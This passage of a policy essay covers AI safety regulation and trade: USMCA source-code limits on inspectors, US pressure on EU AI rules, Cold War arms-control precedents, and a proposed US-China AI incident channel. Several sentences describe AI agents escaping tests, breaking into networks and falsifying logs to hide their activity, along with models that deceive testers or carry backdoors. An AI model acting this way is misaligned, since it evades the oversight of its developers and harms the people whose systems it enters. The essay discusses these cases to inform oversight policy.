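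Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with transparent and fair procedures. A safety statute would have required officials to state which hazard they had found, what repair would be enough, and whether the same standard applied to competitors. The June letter included none of this information. In November BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights from its list, although stolen weights would give a foreign intelligence service far more than a Fable account would.

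### Source-code clauses

Trade agreements can also limit what safety inspectors may demand. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, bars member governments from requiring access to software's source code, or to an algorithm "expressed in that source code", as a condition of import, sale or use. The clause protects companies from governments that would pass their code to a local competitor. It covers only software owned by someone from another member country, so it restricts what Canada can demand from OpenAI, a US company, but not what the United States can demand.

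The second paragraph makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to hand over code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. An inspector who suspects that a model deceived its testers could demand the code. Because the exception is limited by the word "specific", a law that made every developer deposit its code before release would be easier to challenge, although a government could argue that each model's review was a specific examination.

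| What a Canadian inspector might want from an American developer | Does Article 19.16 stand in the way? |
|---|---|
| Test results, safety plans and incident reports | No |
| Access to run the model and test it, without seeing its code | No |
| Training code, after an incident or a worrying test | No, under the exception for regulators |
| Training code from every developer before sale | Probably, unless each review counts as specific |
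| Model weights | Unclear, since weights are numbers that training produces |

Most safety work therefore remains possible. An inspector learns more about a frontier model's behaviour by running it than by reading the code that trained it. The clause would matter more if the inspector needed to check whether a developer had planted a backdoor or used a training method that rewarded the model for hiding mistakes. A government could also invoke USMCA's exceptions for essential security or public safety, but it might have to defend its use of the public safety exception before a trade panel.

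The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a source-code clause like the USMCA's, but it covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure, and does not mention algorithms. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The EU's AI Act expressly lets the Commission seek source code when it evaluates a general-purpose model. A future trade deal with a USMCA-style clause and no exception for regulators would conflict with that power.

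### American pressure on EU rules

The Trump administration has also used tariff threats to oppose foreign digital rules. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to European digital taxes and platform laws. In April the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In August the US and the EU promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Days later, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital rules he considered discriminatory. The threat to limit chip exports extended to allies and concerned policies unrelated to military use.

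On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. Five days later, in Brussels, Lutnick offered better terms on steel and aluminium if the EU changed its digital rules. The Financial Times had reported earlier that month that EU officials were discussing adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. This shows that the US asked for changes and the EU considered them, but the changes also had strong European support. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards were late.

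The final AI Omnibus is evidence against American pressure being the main cause of the delay, because it did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers apply mostly to American developers and enforce the part of the Act that Washington had specifically objected to. Pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to propose a delay, or more reluctant to use its new powers. If the Commission decided not to open a case, there would be little evidence of why.

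### Whether to use trade instruments for safety

The best argument for using trade instruments is that they can influence people whom a domestic safety law cannot reach. No American agency can inspect a laboratory in Shenzhen, but the United States can decide whether that laboratory gets the best chips. Because so few companies can make those chips, an export licence is one of the limited ways a government could require developers to secure model weights or report large training runs. Market access gives similar leverage. The EU's AI Act binds American developers because they want European customers.

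The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a successful precedent from environmental policy. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the agreement. This gave those countries a reason to join, and members could defend the restriction because they were cutting their own production too.

Critics reply that a trade measure makes the safety claim behind it look like protectionism. Beijing accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" after the November rule. American companies make the same complaint about their own government. In Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), an Nvidia executive says that the Diffusion Rule was presented under the "guise" of an anti-China measure and would do nothing for security. Nvidia's interest in selling more chips doesn't make the suspicion unreasonable. Once officials have traded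 one security rule for minerals and sold an exception to another, a foreign government has good reason to treat the next safety rule as a bargaining position.

The World Trade Organization's shrimp case shows how a government can answer this charge. The United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeals judges accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, but ruled against the ban because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries and had insisted on its own methods. The United States kept the ban but changed how it was applied, and won when Malaysia challenged it again in 2001.

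A chip licence meant for safety could follow the same pattern. It would set the same duties for American, French and Chinese laboratories that trained equally capable models, and any of them could meet those duties by securing its weights and reporting its large training runs. Officials could still refuse a military buyer, but only under a separate, explicitly military rule. They could not waive the safety duties in exchange for a fee or a mineral deal. Trade negotiators would resist this, probably because they would lose a useful concession.

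## AI safety talks between the US and Chinese leaders

Governments can bargain with meetings much as they do with computer chips. Beijing can cancel talks on AI accidents in response to a tariff, and Washington can offer to hold such talks in exchange for more rare earths. Some governments try to prevent this with a compartmentalised channel, in which both sides agree to keep talking whatever happens on other issues.

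A compartmentalised channel commits the two leaders to keep talking after a quarrel they can't yet foresee, which requires more than settling one question today and leaving the rest for later. If an American AI agent disabled the computers of a Chinese port in the same week that Washington announced new tariffs, Beijing would have more reason than usual to suspect an attack. If it had suspended the AI talks over the tariffs, its officials might not know whom to call. Cancelling talks is also one of the easiest ways for a government to show anger, so governments are most tempted to do it during disputes, when the talks are most useful.

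### Arms control during the Cold War

In August 1968 Lyndon Johnson was about to announce talks with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear missiles. He dropped the announcement after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, although the invasion did not change the number of missiles on either side.

Richard Nixon made this kind of connection a policy. In February 1969 he wrote to his secretaries of state and defence that Soviet leaders should not expect cooperation on one subject while they exploited tension on another. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted progress on missiles to depend partly on Soviet help in Vietnam and the Middle East. The Soviet Union gave little help on Vietnam, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) still began that November.

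In May 1972 Nixon mined the ports of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks before he was due in Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev received him anyway, and they signed the first SALT agreements. Brezhnev also wanted American trade and a settlement over Germany, and cancelling the summit would have endangered both. Kissinger could therefore argue that the summit, which looks like an example of compartmentalisation, went ahead because of linkage.

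Linkage was harder to control once Congress used it too. In December 1974, Congress passed a law that made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, mainly for Jews. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement within weeks, and emigration in 1975 was well under half its 1973 level.

Jimmy Carter tried to keep the next arms treaty, SALT II, separate from disputes over Soviet conduct in Africa. He and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, which never took place. The treaty might have fallen short of the 67 votes it needed anyway, since many senators already disliked it. Both governments still broadly observed its limits until 1986, when the United States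 deliberately exceeded one of them.

Emergency channels survived better than negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In July 1984, eight months after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, the two governments agreed to upgrade the line to carry maps and documents. Their navies also kept holding most of the yearly meetings required by a 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea.

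These channels cost little, gave neither side an advantage, and did not need a Senate vote. The same is true of an AI incident channel, but a limit on the pace of AI research would be more like SALT II. The precedent is therefore an encouraging sign that the two countries could agree to exchange warnings, but a much weaker sign that they could agree to restrict what either can build.

China has been less willing than the Soviet Union to protect such channels. It cancelled several military meetings after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and did not agree to resume high-level military communication until November 2023. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The United States has also used meetings to signal displeasure, as when its secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of a Chinese balloon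 over American territory.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | Who led | Outcome on AI | What else was on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department technology officials; a senior Chinese diplomat | No agreement announced | Formally nothing, though China complained about technology restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Trade, Taiwan, cyber crime, Russia |
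| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi | An AI dialogue between the two governments, according to China | Aircraft, farm goods, rare earths, Iran |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi, after talks led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Tariffs, coal, drugs, military communication |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, with Bessent present | A promise of closer cooperation and, according to Bessent, human involvement in military decisions | Trade, Taiwan, Iran, new chip controls |

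The Geneva talks came closest to a separate safety track. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. American officials said beforehand that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. The two governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The United States said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China said it had objected to American restrictions.

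The Geneva meeting went ahead on the day Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips, but no second round is known to have taken place before he left office. Keeping trade officials out may have protected the meeting from the tariff dispute, but the participants had little to offer each other in return for a second meeting.

The Lima statement was narrow but well documented. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House and reports that an official Chinese summary echoed its wording. The leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. According to Asia Financial, the Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions, and nuclear arms talks had stalled, so the leaders settled a point that officials had not settled in either set of talks. It was unclear whether further talks would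 follow.

The two governments' accounts differed most after the Beijing summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May, in answer to a question at a press briefing, that the leaders had agreed to hold an AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Stan wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that nothing had been signed in May and that the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not reaching the country.

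In September both governments announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due in or by November. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and lists it seventh of eight results, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both countries had agreed to use that term, according to Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus*. Beijing replied that it respected the American wording. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes this reply as neither confirming nor denying Trump's account.

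The disagreement over names probably makes little practical difference, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for every kind of AI. But it shows that the White House will announce that China has agreed to something China does not confirm. The two governments also differed on arms control. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), largely a reprint of the White House's account, records that Trump advocated nuclear talks with both Russia and China. China's list of results omits this, though it includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

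Trump also limited what the dialogue could do. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought his country was at least a year ahead and did not want to open its technology to China.

### Bessent's two roles

Bessent oversees both the AI dialogue and much of the trade relationship. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that he would lead the American side in the first official AI talks of Trump's presidency. The talks took place in New York shortly before the September summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on the incident channel at the talks.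 His Treasury also helped draft the November rule on overseas data centres, which Beijing opposes.

This arrangement has advantages. Bessent can take an AI problem straight to Trump, and he already deals regularly with Chinese economic officials. He can also see when a tariff announcement would disrupt an AI meeting and try to delay the announcement. A technical specialist would probably not have that influence.

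No American official is known to be responsible for keeping the AI talks going when trade talks fail. If Bessent offered to share a testing method in the same week he asked for rare earths, Chinese officials might reasonably treat the two as one offer. They could also refuse an AI meeting to punish him over chips, since he is responsible for both.

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence.

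He is partly right about competition. If neither government wants a machine to start a war, both gain from the promise, and neither has to give up chips or models to keep it. But human approval takes time, and speed is a military advantage. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Liao thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. Commanders could then formally approve strikes without having time to judge them.

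Bessent's wording also leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The first statement would cover a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles, a use the Pentagon's rules allow. The second might cover only an invasion or a large air strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

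China is not known to have confirmed Bessent's account, and VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. Xi did say that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua. His statement is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is a general principle and does not mention the armed forces.

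Trump's account was also less specific than Bessent's. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that he told reporters in Shenzhen that both leaders thought at least minimal safety measures were good, but that they had not discussed definitions. Xi may have accepted the military point in private, or Bessent may have read it into a broader remark. Until Beijing puts that point in writing, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the firmer commitment, though it covers much less.

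It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit began, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had expected it to cover the testing of advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not list that subject. An hour-long meeting between the leaders that also covered trade and Iran would leave little time to discuss testing methods.

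### How an incident alert might work

Bessent says either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes reports that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and enters the network of a hospital in Shanghai. The company first has to notice, which may take time if the agent hides its activity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do this by falsifying logs, according to VOA. The company then has to tell the US government. No federal law specifically requires frontier developers to do so, and the October guidance from three American agencies only advises it.

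American officials would next have to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to report to Beijing. If they reported it, someone in China would have to receive the message at any hour, understand it and find the hospital. An attacker could send a false apology to gain time, so Chinese officials would probably ask for technical evidence that the message was true, such as the addresses from which the agent was operating. That evidence might reveal how the company builds or tests its models.

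Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then agree on when to notify each other. The channel between them therefore depends on domestic safety rules. The incident reports in the FRONTIER Act would provide much of what the American side needs. China has had rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents since 2025, but they were not designed for models that escape during a test.

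Specialists suggest different thresholds for an alert. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, officials would receive fewer alerts and might take each one more seriously. But the Shanghai hospital might get no warning of an agent in its network until the agent had done damage. Governments could use both thresholds by notifying technical staff early of any confirmed intrusion and alerting senior officials only when it threatened serious harm.

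Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This matters for the channel because a government can admit an accident without admitting hostility, but has little reason to warn a country it plans to attack. It might still warn of an attack by criminals or terrorists on its territory. Sisson adds that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

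An ambiguous incident might also need to be handled through the military channel, since the September understandings provide for a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces. If the technical staff called an intrusion an accident while the generals said nothing, the other side might not know whether to believe the explanation. The two governments would need to agree in advance which channel to use first.

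Triolo suggests staffing the channel with dedicated technical officials within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The existing institutions could be CAISI in the United States and its counterpart in China, a network of institutes, but neither could compel a company to stop an incident. Triolo also thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, depending on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

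### What each side wants from the talks

Chinese officials link the dialogue to global governance of AI. Guo called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump, by contrast, opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. The two governments can exchange warnings without resolving this disagreement, but they would have to resolve it before agreeing on common rules for other countries.

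Some Chinese commentators are more suspicious. In July, they argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls further anyway (Asia Times, 2026). The November rule on data centres probably strengthened that view. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm from its chip measures. He did not call for ending the AI talks, but he treated the chip rule as a test of the whole relationship.

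Most American supporters of the talks also want to keep the chip controls. Bessent told CNBC that the right restrictions were in place, and presented the military agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience that dialogue was a matter of "self-preservation". She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", according to Chow.

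If the US and China each attend safety talks mainly to find the other's weaknesses, a frank report of an accident helps the rival. The Cold War hotline mostly avoided this problem because its messages revealed little about how either side's weapons worked. An AI channel could do the same if each country had to report only the effects of an incident and the steps needed to contain it, without describing the model.

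Others expect the two governments to do little more than talk. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks the American lead complicates cooperation because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Each side hopes to lead, so neither wants to lock in the present balance.

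This argument gives good reason not to expect limits on AI development, but little reason to reject an incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union maintained a line of communication even as they competed for the lead. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests that talks begin with how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. That would be a modest result, but it could help officials agree on what counts as an incident before one occurs.

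### Signs that the AI channel is separate

The Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen partly tested whether AI safety talks could be kept separate from trade disputes. Three days before it, the United States announced its rule on overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders still discussed AI safety, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on it.

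But this evidence also fits linkage. Xi wanted to stop further chip controls, and Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers, so both had reasons to hold the summit whatever they thought of AI safety. The AI talks may have survived because they were part of a meeting that neither leader wanted to lose, as may have happened with the missile talks in 1972. AI talks that continued while trade talks were suspended would be clearer evidence of separation.

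Several other signs would show whether the channel has become separate:

| Sign | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The dialogue meets on a fixed schedule, apart from summits and trade talks | Not known to have happened |
| Named officials run it and have no trade duties | Bessent leads for the United States; the channel's staff are unknown |
| Both governments publish the same threshold and procedure for alerts | Neither has published any |
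| Staff send routine test messages | None reported |
| A government reports an incident that embarrasses it | None reported |
| Meetings continue while tariffs rise or chip controls tighten | The leaders talked despite the November rule, but at a wider summit |
| Neither side offers or withholds a meeting in return for a concession | No public case, but private bargaining would be hard to detect |

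Routine test messages would be a small but useful sign. Operators of the Cold War hotline sent them every hour, so silence would have shown that something was wrong. An AI channel that nobody had used before a crisis might fail because of an outdated telephone number or a missing translator. Regular use would also make a suspension visible, and a government might hesitate to cut a line its own technical staff relied on.

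Trade talks have so far moved faster than AI talks. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agricultural working group planned to meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials can therefore discuss soybeans and tariffs between summits. The AI dialogue has no publicly known equivalent, so it depends more on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." which offers little reassurance about their successors.

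The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will probably be decided there, so the leaders will again discuss AI and trade at the same meeting. A published alert procedure or a date for a separate meeting of AI specialists would be better evidence of progress than another general promise of human control.

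The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it. If it lapses and tariffs return, Beijing will have a reason to cancel meetings that Washington values, which could include talks on AI incidents.
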